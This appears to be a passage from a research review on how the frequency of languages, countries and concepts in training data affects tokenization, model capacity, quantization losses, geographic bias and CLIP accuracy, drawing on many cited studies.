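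Kim and Jung trained tokenizers with 32,000 entries on two mixtures of 101 languages. Cutting English from 29.2% of the text to 1.0% raised the number of tokens in an English sentence by only about a fifth. Chinese, Japanese and Korean needed 35% to 40% more tokens when their combined share fell from 26.5% to 3.0%.

Extra entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary also have diminishing returns for a common language. GPT-4o's tokenizer has twice as many entries as GPT-4's. In Kim and Jung's comparison, it used 38% fewer tokens across 204 languages but only 1% fewer for English.

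Some of the differences come from how text is encoded, not from frequency. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for a Thai character. A tokenizer that has learned no merges for a script needs a token for every byte. Kim and Jung built a tokenizer that uses two symbols instead of three for three-byte characters. With the same training text, it cut the average sentence in Santali, an Indian language, from 341 tokens to 223.

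Arnett and colleagues removed differences in data share by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language. Even with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes, token counts varied widely across the 97 languages. One reason is that languages differ in how often they use spaces, and tokenizers usually cannot merge text across a space.

When a language needs more tokens for the same text, models are slower and more expensive to use in that language, but it is less clear whether their answers are worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects and found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations. But languages that need more tokens also tend to have less training text, which may explain the lower accuracy. When Kim and Jung trained language models on the same text with different tokenizers, the differences in quality were small and mixed.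 However, that text did not include the languages whose token counts had changed most, such as Santali.

### Adding languages to a model of fixed size

Developers usually don't assign the rest of a model's parameters to particular languages, so training determines how languages share them. Conneau and colleagues found that increasing the number of training languages from 7 to 15 helped, especially for Swahili and Urdu, which had little text. But increasing it from 7 to 100 lowered average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7% on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They called this decline the curse of multilinguality.

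Widening the 30-language model raised its performance to match the 7-language model's, which suggests that limited capacity was part of the problem. An even wider model for 100 languages still performed worse. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 entries.

Adding languages can also reduce the training each one gets. Chang and colleagues separated this effect from capacity by keeping the text in one language fixed and adding text in ten others. Their models had at most 45 million parameters. For languages with a million tokens, the added text could help as much as 33% more text in the language itself. The models did consistently worse on languages with a billion tokens, in some cases as if more than 85% of the text in that language had been removed. Limited capacity is the likely explanation, since the amount of that text had not changed.

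The effect was much weaker in larger models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, increasing their number from 25 to 400 left the English loss unchanged at 2.678. This is a lenient test, because the rarest of the 400 have so little text that they barely compete with English.

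Foroutan and colleagues also varied the amount of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages rose once English made up at least half of the text. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the text with almost no harm to the other languages. The amount of text in a language therefore mattered more than its share, unlike in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies.

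Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used hundreds of training runs to estimate how much capacity each additional language needs. For a model with N parameters and K languages, each with D tokens, they fitted the loss as

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that adding languages increases the loss due to limited model size. The negative exponent on K in the third term means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are more languages to learn from.

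According to this formula, a model can cover four times as many languages at the same loss if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then has 32% less text. If languages shared nothing, the model would need four times as many parameters. The formula assumes equal amounts of text for every language, so it doesn't show how well a model learns a rare language alongside a dominant one.

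Adding languages can still reduce performance when a model is trained for a narrower task. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and was about 40% lower with twelve, although each added language increased the total amount of data. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) added languages during a later stage of training and found a clear decline only in the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, and on just one of two tasks.

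Theory also gives reason to expect that adding languages requires only a modest increase in capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a representation space shared by all languages can keep its quality if its capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. That logarithm triples when the number of languages goes from 10 to 1,000. However, trained models got worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data, compute and the evaluation method.

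### Neurons that respond to one language

In several models, English has the largest share of the training data but the fewest dedicated neurons, so the number of dedicated neurons does not follow data share. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) selected the 1% of neurons in LLaMA-2 70B whose activity was most concentrated on one or a few of seven languages. Of these, 836 were specific to English, compared with 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English across models, and very high proportions for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some of them.

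The neuron counts do not closely follow the scarcity of training text either. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 8,239 such neurons for Welsh in Mistral-Nemo-12B and only 2,028 for Georgian. Even the ranking of the languages can depend on how many neurons researchers select, as these counts for Llama-3.1 from *Language Arithmetics* (2025) show.

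| Language | Specific neurons when selecting 1% | When selecting 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 3,803 |
| French | 269 | 1,786 |

Chinese has more specific neurons than Maltese and Afrikaans in the first column but far fewer than either in the second.

As with cultures, the method counts only neurons that few other languages use, so a language with a higher count is not necessarily better represented. Suppose a model uses 1,000 neurons for English, 950 of them shared with other languages, and 400 for Maltese, 200 of them shared. Maltese then has 200 unshared neurons and English has 50, but the model uses two and a half times as many neurons for English in total.

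Some of a rare language's neurons may also do work that a common language doesn't need, such as piecing together words that the tokenizer has split. These neurons do affect performance, since switching off the French ones in LLaMA-2 made the model much worse at predicting French text.

### What a rare language can borrow

A model can reuse concepts it learned in one language when it learns another. If it has learned a feature for the sun mostly from English, it only has to learn from Swahili text to connect "jua" to that feature. Templeton and colleagues found shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including a Golden Gate Bridge feature that responds to text about the bridge in English and other languages. Sharing would explain why, in Longpre and colleagues' formula, a model needs only 1.4 times as many parameters to cover four times as many languages.

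How much a language gains from being trained alongside another depends on the partner language. Longpre and colleagues estimated how training on half one language and half another affects learning of the first, with a score of 0 if the second neither helps nor hurts. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Partners slowed learning on average, but less when the two languages shared a script (an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that did not). Urdu and Pashto, which have little text, did badly with every partner.

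Text in a related language doesn't always help a language with little training text the most. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on several Slavic languages alongside a large amount of English or Russian. English and Russian helped about equally when they made up no more than half of the text. Above that, Russian was slightly better when the other languages had very little text. A mixture of English and Russian worked best.

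A model for one language can also build on earlier training in many languages. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch on one language with continuing to train a multilingual model on it. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text, so starting from a multilingual model should be better for most languages.

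Borrowing from other languages should work worst for what is specific to a language, such as its spelling and grammar, and for concepts that people write about almost only in that language, which may include a local dish or village official. Learning the language from shared features would not supply facts about these concepts. Consistent with this, Namazifard and Galke found that 56.7% of culture-specific neurons were not language-specific, so models seem to store much of their information about a culture separately from its language. For a local concept, the number of mentions in the rare language itself probably matters most.

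### What quantization costs

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it costs less to run. As with pruning in image models, average scores can hide uneven losses. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in more than 20 languages. On automatic tests, performance fell more in languages with non-Latin scripts, and human raters noticed damage that those tests missed.

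The differences between languages can be large in small models. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) took models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and stored each weight in 3 bits. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

Quantization can prevent a model from ever giving certain tokens the highest score. If a token's row in the language-model head is halfway between two others, its score is always halfway between theirs, so it can never be higher than both. More generally, a token can never score highest if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Rare tokens tend to have rows with small norms that lie close together near the interior of this shape, and rounding the weights can move them inside it.

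*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) counted the tokens that models lose in this way. In a Qwen model, 3,827 of the lost tokens carry language. Only 266 of these are in Latin script, although most of the vocabulary is Latin, while 964 are Korean and 603 are Chinese. Chinese is common in Qwen's training data, so the rarity of individual tokens probably explains the losses better than the rarity of the language does.

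None of these studies varied a language's share of the training data while keeping its script the same. The damage outside English may therefore reflect the writing system and the tokenizer as well as a shortage of training text.

### The cost of giving rare languages more

The simplest remedy is to sample rare languages more often during training. For XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power 0.3, as in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. Higher powers helped English and French but hurt Swahili and Urdu, and lower powers did the reverse.

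Foroutan and colleagues measured how this kind of sampling affects English. With 400 other languages and the same 40 billion tokens of English, the English loss was 2.707, compared with 2.678 under natural proportions, which makes perplexity about 3% higher. English benchmark scores were also about seven points lower, but adding languages cannot explain most of that gap, because it was nearly as large with 25 languages, when the losses were almost equal. Oversampling also has limited benefits for the rare languages, because it repeats the same text. Longpre and colleagues saw diminishing returns from repetition in Hindi and Swahili.

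Changing the vocabulary has a different drawback. If its size stays fixed, entries for rare languages displace entries for common ones, which is why English needed about a fifth more tokens in Kim and Jung's experiment. A vocabulary built for one language can also fail on languages in other scripts. Câmara found that a tokenizer built for Portuguese needed fewer tokens than six widely used ones for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South, but replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a single "unknown" token.

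A larger vocabulary avoids this competition but uses more parameters. Adding 10,000 entries to the vocabulary of a model with a width of 4,096 adds 41 million parameters, or 82 million if the model has a separate output matrix. This can be worthwhile even if the rest of the network has to shrink. Conneau and colleagues increased a 100-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries while keeping its total size constant, and average accuracy on XNLI rose by 2.8%. Kim and Jung's change to the encoding needs only 256 extra basic symbols, and in their multilingual tokenizers it slightly reduced the number of tokens for English too.

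Developers can also add parameters that serve only one language. Thomas added a correction for each language to the quantized models, which increased the parameter count by 0.12% per language. For languages with non-Latin scripts, these corrections reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity caused by quantization, but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test. For languages very different from English, they recovered 3 to 9 percentage points more than a correction of the same size shared by all languages.

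The original weights do not change, so a correction for one language should not affect the others when it is switched off. The main drawback is the extra storage, since corrections for 100 languages would make the model about 12% larger.

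## Countries, wealth and presence on the web

Countries are a convenient test of whether representation follows frequency, because there are only about 200 of them and almost all have public statistics. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, argued that language models represent rich countries better than poor ones because people write more about rich countries, and models better represent what appears more often in their training data.

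Even if both steps hold, the overall effect can be weak. If wealth affects representation only through mentions, the correlation between wealth and representation should be roughly the product of the correlations for the two steps. For example, correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 would give 0.24.

### From economic size to mentions

Zhou and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google language model that predicts missing words. They estimated how often each country's name appeared in BERT's training data by counting names in Wikipedia and a collection of books. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with GDP.

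Individual countries can still be far from the trend. Qatar's economy was nearly 12 times the size of Jamaica's, but its name appeared 22,766 times, compared with 40,257 for Jamaica. Syria appeared 53,987 times, more than twice as often as Angola, whose economy was four times as large. Some counts are probably too high, because "Guinea" is part of "Papua New Guinea" and Chad is also a man's name.

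The pattern is similar in image captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* examines English captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses and roads, in three large collections. More than half of the captions did not mention a place. Among those that did, the number of captions per country in Re-LAION had a correlation of 0.84 with GDP but only 0.26 with population. Fifteen countries accounted for 77% of these captions in Re-LAION, and for 71% to 74% in the other two collections.

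Across the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that mentioned a place. South America accounted for 1.8% and Africa for 3.8%. Africa's share is close to its share of CLIP's regional neurons (about 4%), although OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, audited 16 datasets. In the five that pair images with text, they searched for names of countries, nationalities and cities, and compared each country's share of the mentions with its share of GDP. The average correlation was 0.78 on logarithmic scales.

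| Predictor | Variation in mentions explained |
|---|---|
| GDP | 61% |
| Tourist arrivals | 35% |
| Population | 25% |
| GDP per person | 21% |
| Share of people using the internet | 11% |
| GDP and population together | 62% |

GDP is population multiplied by GDP per person. Once GDP is known, population adds almost nothing to a prediction of how often a country is mentioned, so doubling a country's population should go with about as many extra mentions as doubling its GDP per person. "Wealth" here therefore means the size of an economy, not how well off its people are. India is far from rich per person, but it is among the countries these collections mention most often.

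The regressions leave out countries with fewer than a million people. This excludes Iceland, which had more mentions than any other country in one collection, CC12M, possibly because of repeated content. Countries with no mentions also can't appear on a logarithmic scale, so the results provide little information about the least visible countries. For RedCaps, a collection from Reddit, the regression covers only 30 countries.

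The language of the text changes which countries appear. South America's share of captions rises from 1.8% in English to 26.4% in Spanish. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the US share fell from 20.0% in English text to 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese, but the correlation with GDP was still 0.75. However, three of these four languages are spoken mainly in rich countries, so the result may not hold for text in Swahili or Bengali.

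### How BERT represented common and rare countries

Zhou and colleagues tested whether each country's name had its own token, whether the model represented the country as distinct from others, and whether it could produce the name when the context called for it.

Of 159 one-word country names, 134 had their own token. Across all 193 countries, frequency explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens per name. We would expect a link, because developers build vocabularies from common strings. The differences were larger for cities. Among cities with one-word names and more than 100,000 people, 53 of 64 in the UK had their own token, compared with only one of 89 in Nigeria, Lagos.

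Zhou and colleagues measured distinctness by averaging BERT's activations for each of the 134 names over its last four layers, then calculating the cosine similarity between countries. The rarest tenth of countries had an average similarity to one another of 0.610, compared with 0.582 for the most common tenth. Frequency explained only about 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to all the others.

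The effect is small. On the fitted line, a country mentioned ten times as often has an average similarity about 0.014 lower, compared with a typical value of about 0.63. When the researchers put every name into the same 20 sentences, frequency still explained 9% of the variation, so differences in context do not account for the whole effect. But the difference for ten times as many mentions shrank to about 0.006.

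One of the paper's examples makes the effect look much larger. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 to 21 other countries, and Haiti to 59. But a small difference in average similarity can produce a large difference in the number of countries above a cutoff. If each country's similarities to the other 133 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a country with an average of 0.65 would have about 21 others above the cutoff, and one with an average of 0.69 would have about 56.

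Cosine similarity is also a questionable measure here. Zhou and colleagues cite their own finding, from another 2022 paper, that it underestimates how similar frequent words are. Countries that are mentioned often may therefore look more distinct than they are. The result also depends on how researchers combine the tokens when BERT splits a name into several. These names were more similar to one another than single-token names were (0.668 compared with 0.628) when the researchers averaged the tokens, but less similar (0.589 compared with 0.625) when they used only the first token.

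Countries with very similar activations can also each have substantial capacity of their own. Suppose the activations for Haiti and Jamaica share a component of length 1.2 because both are Caribbean countries, and each has its own component of length 0.8, perpendicular to everything else. Their cosine similarity is 1.44/(1.44 + 0.64), or about 0.69, but each country has a full dimension to itself, and a linear readout could tell them apart perfectly.

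To test recognition, Zhou and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 countries, hid the country's name and had BERT predict it. They report 42% accuracy for common countries and 26% for rare ones. But the same two figures appear in a table that groups countries by GDP, so they may compare rich countries with poor ones. The table also covers two related models: multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages, and RoBERTa, which was trained on more than 160 gigabytes of text, far more than BERT.

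| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Highest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% |

These gaps are much larger than the geometric effect, but they could arise even if BERT represented every country equally well. Suppose a hidden name could be either France or Haiti, and nothing in the sentence favors either. The best prediction is France, because that name is more common in BERT's training data. In a test with equal numbers of sentences about each country, BERT would get every such sentence about France right and every one about Haiti wrong.

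BERT predicted some country names much more often than others. The ten countries it predicted most often made up 25% of its predictions and the ten it predicted least often made up 2%, although any ten countries were the correct answer 7.5% of the time. But some of its errors are harder to explain as sensible guesses under uncertainty. For example, its predictions for the poorest country in the world were China, India and Brazil.

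### Does wealth matter once frequency is known?

Zhou and colleagues did not test GDP and frequency together, but their correlations allow a rough estimate of how much GDP matters apart from frequency. A country's average similarity to other countries correlated at −0.28 with GDP and about −0.29 with frequency. If GDP mattered only because of its link with frequency, we would expect its correlation with similarity to be about 0.82 × −0.29, or −0.24, which is close to the actual −0.28.

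Assuming that all three correlations are comparable, holding frequency constant shrinks the correlation between GDP and similarity to about −0.08, and holding GDP constant shrinks the correlation between frequency and similarity to about −0.11. With 134 countries, neither is clearly different from zero. The data therefore provide no good evidence that wealth matters beyond its link with frequency, but they also can't establish that frequency is what matters.

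An experiment gives better evidence that frequency matters. Zhou and colleagues chose 20 countries at random and trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each. BERT's accuracy at predicting the countries' names when they were hidden rose from 32% to 45%. The countries' GDP had not changed, so the extra mentions must have caused the improvement. However, these were the last sentences BERT saw in training, which may have given them more influence than the same number of mentions spread throughout training.

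Wealth can also affect a country's representation because the model has learned how wealthy the country is. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, studied 40 European countries in four models that turn sentences into lists of numbers. He used sentences meaning "They come from" a given country, in 13 languages, and found the direction in which these lists varied most. This direction usually separated Eastern from Western Europe, and its average correlation with GDP ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across the models.

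A model may represent the wealth of Luxembourg and Moldova along the same direction in its activations. The two countries would then be far apart because one is rich and the other poor, even if the model used no more capacity for Luxembourg. A correlation between GDP and the geometry of a model's activations is therefore weak evidence about how the model allocates capacity.

### Gaps in newer models

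More recent studies mostly test models' knowledge of countries, not the geometry of their activations. They still find gaps in that knowledge, but not always between rich and poor countries.

In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) wrote 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories, such as how far apart two towns are. They tested four models, none of them among the strongest from the leading companies. All four were more accurate on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points. Without outside help, Gemini 3 Flash, which had the largest gap, answered 23% of the questions correctly. The model with the smallest gap answered only 2% correctly, which left little room for a difference.

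When Böckling and colleagues gave the models the relevant facts and a tool for running code, accuracy rose but the gap widened to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. Missing knowledge therefore probably does not explain the whole gap. But questions about high-income countries came with about twice as many facts, which may be why the models did better on them. With the facts and the tool, every model was least accurate on low-income countries and most accurate on one of the two middle-income groups.

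Other tests find gaps between regions. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. *TiEBe* (2025) reports that models recall notable events more accurately for wealthier countries, and that the gaps between regions are still large for GPT-4.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States, but 12% of those about Ethiopia.

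There are also exceptions. In *ListQA*, South America was among the regions on which models did best, although it accounts for a small share of English captions and relatively few of the test's questions. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which asks about times in different places, Llama 3 70B did best on African countries, possibly because few of them change their clocks for summer, so there is less to know. Its results showed no clear pattern by income. A country's frequency may matter less when a test requires only one simple fact about it.

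The language of the questions also affects the results. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were generally more proficient in English, but the local language had an advantage for knowledge of the local culture in nearly every case. An English-only test can therefore underestimate what a model has stored about a country.

It is hard to say whether the gaps have narrowed since 2022, because these tests use different questions, countries and scores. If a model stores facts above a threshold frequency, and the threshold falls as models grow, gaps should close on well-known facts and persist on obscure ones. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) gives limited support for this. None of the models tested did equally well on all nine countries, but GPT-4 was fairly even across languages when asked where monuments are.

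*Where Do Images Come From?* had an old image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.3, make 250 images of each object in each country. The images looked fairly realistic, but on every continent they covered almost none of the variety in the real photographs. The range was narrow even for countries with many training images, so a shortage of training images can't be the only explanation.

More images of a country do not always mean more varied images. In Re-LAION, the correlation between the number of images of a country and their diversity was 0.54. Norway had more images than Mexico, but they were less varied because many showed mountains and other scenery. Counting mentions can therefore overestimate how much a model could learn about a country.

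### Which harms have evidence

Zhou and colleagues describe the closeness of poorer countries in BERT's representations as a harm, because a system could confuse these countries with one another. For example, a search engine that treated any similarity above 0.7 as a match would return many more countries for Haiti than for France. But this depends on the system using raw similarities and a single cutoff, and the geometric results do not show that BERT mixed up two countries in its answers.

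Direct evidence shows that models produce some country names too rarely. In the test of hidden names, BERT could fill each gap with only one token, so it could never produce "Andorra", which it splits into two tokens. Models that write token by token do not have this limit, but they can still favor some countries. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave ten such models 955 versions of the prompt "I live in" and compared each country's probability with its share of the world's English speakers. They counted a country as erased if its share of English speakers was more than three times its probability.

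GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Of 127 countries, 105 were not erased in any of the ten models, but Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were erased in all of them.

To measure the total amount of erasure, Schwöbel and colleagues added up

p log(p/q)

over all erased countries, where p is a country's share of English speakers and q is the probability the model gives it. If a country has 10% of the speakers and a probability of 2%, it adds 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16. The total for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, was 0.46. When they replaced the model's probabilities with each country's share of mentions in its training data, the total was also 0.46. Measured against the training data instead of the population, the model's own erasure was only 0.08.

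GPT-NeoX therefore reproduced the imbalance in its training data almost exactly. Training favors this, because a model predicts the next token better when it has learned how often each name occurs. That would also explain why model size made little difference, since even a small model can learn how common each name is. The result is weak evidence about capacity, because a model could store as much about Uganda as about Canada and still mention Canada more often.

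Worse service is the harm with the most evidence from recent models. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were on average 29.5% more accurate at checking claims from the Global North than from the Global South. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models do poorly on places in Cairo, Kabul and Sucre but better on those in New York. However, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) describes errors about population density and infant mortality as systematic but not severe.

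Models can also leave out what people have written about a country in its own language. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compares models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, it finds a significant difference in how much of each Wikipedia's content the claims reflect.

These studies measure answers but don't measure how those answers affect people. The gap in fact-checking may exist partly because claims from some regions were harder to check. Average scores can also hide problems that affect only some regions. In *ListQA*, 78% of the questions concern North America, so a model could get every question about Africa wrong and still score well overall.

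### More data, more training and retrieval

Adding data does not close the gaps if the new data have the same imbalance. Multilingual BERT and RoBERTa were trained on more text than BERT, but they were still much more accurate on countries with a high GDP. The difference in accuracy between the highest and lowest quarters by GDP was 25 points in RoBERTa, compared with 16 in BERT. Zhou and colleagues suggest that multilingual data didn't help because the next largest Wikipedias were in German, French and Polish.

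Training BERT on 20 chosen countries raised its accuracy on them by 13 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the rest by about 3 points. Because the second group was much larger, average accuracy across all 134 countries, weighted equally, fell slightly, from 31.6% to 31.2%.

The chosen countries also rose from 18% to 44% of BERT's guesses, although they were the right answer only 15% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change in what BERT guesses when it is unsure, rather than from better knowledge of these countries. Training on all countries equally would avoid favoring 20 of them, but it would require enough text about each.

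Schwöbel and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 directly to name countries in proportion to their shares of English speakers. This greatly reduced erasure, including with pronouns that were not in the training prompts, but worked less well with new verbs. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 5%. The training changed how often the model names each country but gave it no new facts, so it would not help someone who asks about Uganda's history.

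A model can also look facts up instead of storing them. This helped all the open models in the tests by Böckling and colleagues, but part of the problem then lies with the search engine and the sources it finds. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do. It also cites earlier research finding that more representative training data is typically not enough to improve local knowledge.

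### Representational guarantees

Zhou and colleagues propose that developers guarantee a minimum quality of representation for important entities such as countries. For example, every country's name could have its own token, a minimum distinctness from other countries and a minimum rate of recognition. They leave the details to future work. They also recommend that developers publish how often words occur in their training data, so that users can see which entities are at risk.

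Giving every country its own token would add few parameters to a model. Even adding every one-word city with more than 100,000 people would take fewer than 2,900 tokens, or about 12 million parameters in a model with a width of 4,096. But a token provides no information about the place it names, so if "Eswatini" remains rare in the training data, the model still has few examples to learn about the country from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated token might not solve every problem caused by low frequency.

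Guaranteeing distinctness is harder to justify. Developers could push the directions for all countries apart without teaching the model anything new about them. Some directions should also be close, because the countries they represent have a lot in common. A model that represented Norway as no more similar to Sweden than to Fiji would space countries more evenly, but would probably be less useful.

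Setting a minimum rate for naming each country requires a standard for how often a model should name it. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) spells out the standard that Schwöbel and colleagues imply, which is that if 10% of English speakers are Indian, a model should complete "I live in" with "India" 10% of the time. This is reasonable for a prompt about a random English speaker, but it makes no sense for a question like which country produces the most cocoa, where the model should give the right answer. Estimates of the number of English speakers in each country are also unreliable, and they are missing for much of central Africa.

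Any guarantee also requires deciding which entities deserve one. Countries are an easy case because there is a widely accepted list, but the same argument could apply to languages, ethnic groups and cities. If capacity is limited, each entity added to the list may leave less for those not on it, although a few hundred countries should take up little of a large model's capacity.

A minimum accuracy on a fixed set of questions about each country would be easier to defend than a minimum distance between directions, because it concerns the answers users receive. Böckling and colleagues sample places by national income and population density, and their sampling method could form part of such a test. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) proposes an index of how evenly models simulate people's values across 59 countries. Neither the sampling method nor the index would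 ensure that a model knows the local facts its users care about, so people from each country would have to help choose the questions.

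## Predicting which concepts a model will represent well

Nobody can test a model on every concept that might matter, but anyone with enough computing power can count how often each concept occurs in open training data. These counts would be useful if they predicted which concepts the model represents poorly. The largest study of how well they do this covers models that connect images with text.

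### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most were objects, such as a tench (a freshwater fish), but some were scenes or activities. The researchers tested ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators, whose training data came from five collections, each containing 3 million to 400 million captioned images.

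To count concepts in captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form and built an index of the captions that contain it. For a concept of several words, they kept the captions that contained all of those words. An image-tagging model called RAM++ identified which concepts appeared in each picture. The main count is the number of image–caption pairs in which both methods found the concept. Captions alone can mislead, because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

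CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of every possible class and choosing the best match. Average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times a concept appeared in the training data. The table shows this for three CLIP models of the same design, each trained on a different dataset.

| Matching pairs in the training data | CC-3M (3 million pairs) | CC-12M (12 million) | LAION-400M (400 million) |
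|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% | 52% |
| 1–10 | 12% | 26% | 52% |
| 10–100 | 17% | 32% | 57% |
| 100–1,000 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39% | 57% | 71% |

Suppose that accuracy is 40% for concepts with 100 images and rises by 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase. Reaching 48% then takes 900 more images, reaching 56% takes another 9,000, and reaching 64% takes another 90,000. Doubling the number of images adds only about 2.4 points. This fits the claim if it means only that capacity rises with frequency, although accuracy is not a direct measure of capacity.

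Accuracy on a concept can improve without more images of it. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs, accuracy was 27% in the model trained on CC-3M and 61% in the one trained on LAION-400M. A larger dataset apparently raises accuracy at every concept frequency, so a model must learn something about rare concepts from images of other things. A concept's count in one dataset therefore can't be converted into an accuracy for a model trained on another.

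Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, which makes it miss some genuine ones. A concept with a count of zero may therefore still appear in the training data, so the top row does not prove that the LAION model recognized things it was never trained on.

The trend held in two checks. A model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures was much less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with frequency. The same trend appeared in a model trained entirely on generated images and captions. However, neither check changed a concept's frequency while keeping its difficulty fixed. The rarest concepts include many bird species and aircraft models, which would be hard to tell apart at any frequency. This difficulty may partly explain why the best model scored 72% on a new test of 290 rare concepts, compared with 83% on ImageNet.

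In the two smallest collections, accuracy also sometimes dipped for the most common concepts, those with more than 10,000 matching pairs. Many of the words involved have several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", or cover very varied things, such as "dog". For image generators, the main score measured how attractive the pictures were, and the trends in existing human ratings were inconsistent. Volunteers therefore judged the accuracy of generated portraits of 360 public figures. The share of accurate portraits rose with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in captions.

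All these trends describe averages over groups of concepts with similar counts. A single concept can be far from its group's average, so even a strong trend may predict it poorly.

### Combinations of concepts

Most pictures and sentences combine several concepts, in too many combinations for a model to see each one often. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on samples whose objects each appeared in the training data, but never in that combination. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often for these as for familiar combinations. Its success rate rose with the geometric mean of the objects' counts in the training data.

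The geometric mean of two objects' image counts is the square root of their product. If one object has 1,000,000 images and the other has 100, the mean is 10,000. Adding 900 images of the rare object raises the mean as much as adding 9 million of the common one, so collecting more images of the rare object is much more efficient.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the combination matters too. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

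PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If two unrelated words each occur in 1% of captions, they should appear together in about 0.01% of them. If they appear together in 0.1%, which is 10 times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of 10. The researchers generated pictures of 200,000 pairs, each consisting of an ImageNet object and something else. CLIP's accuracy on the object was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. This gap was only slightly smaller in the largest model (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

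The two studies are compatible because their tests differ. A caption may name several objects, and recognizing one or two of them can be enough to find the right picture. In Qu and Xie's test, the model had to name one object with another present as a distractor. How often the individual concepts appear in the training data therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of how well a model will represent their combination, but the estimate is probably too high for unusual combinations.

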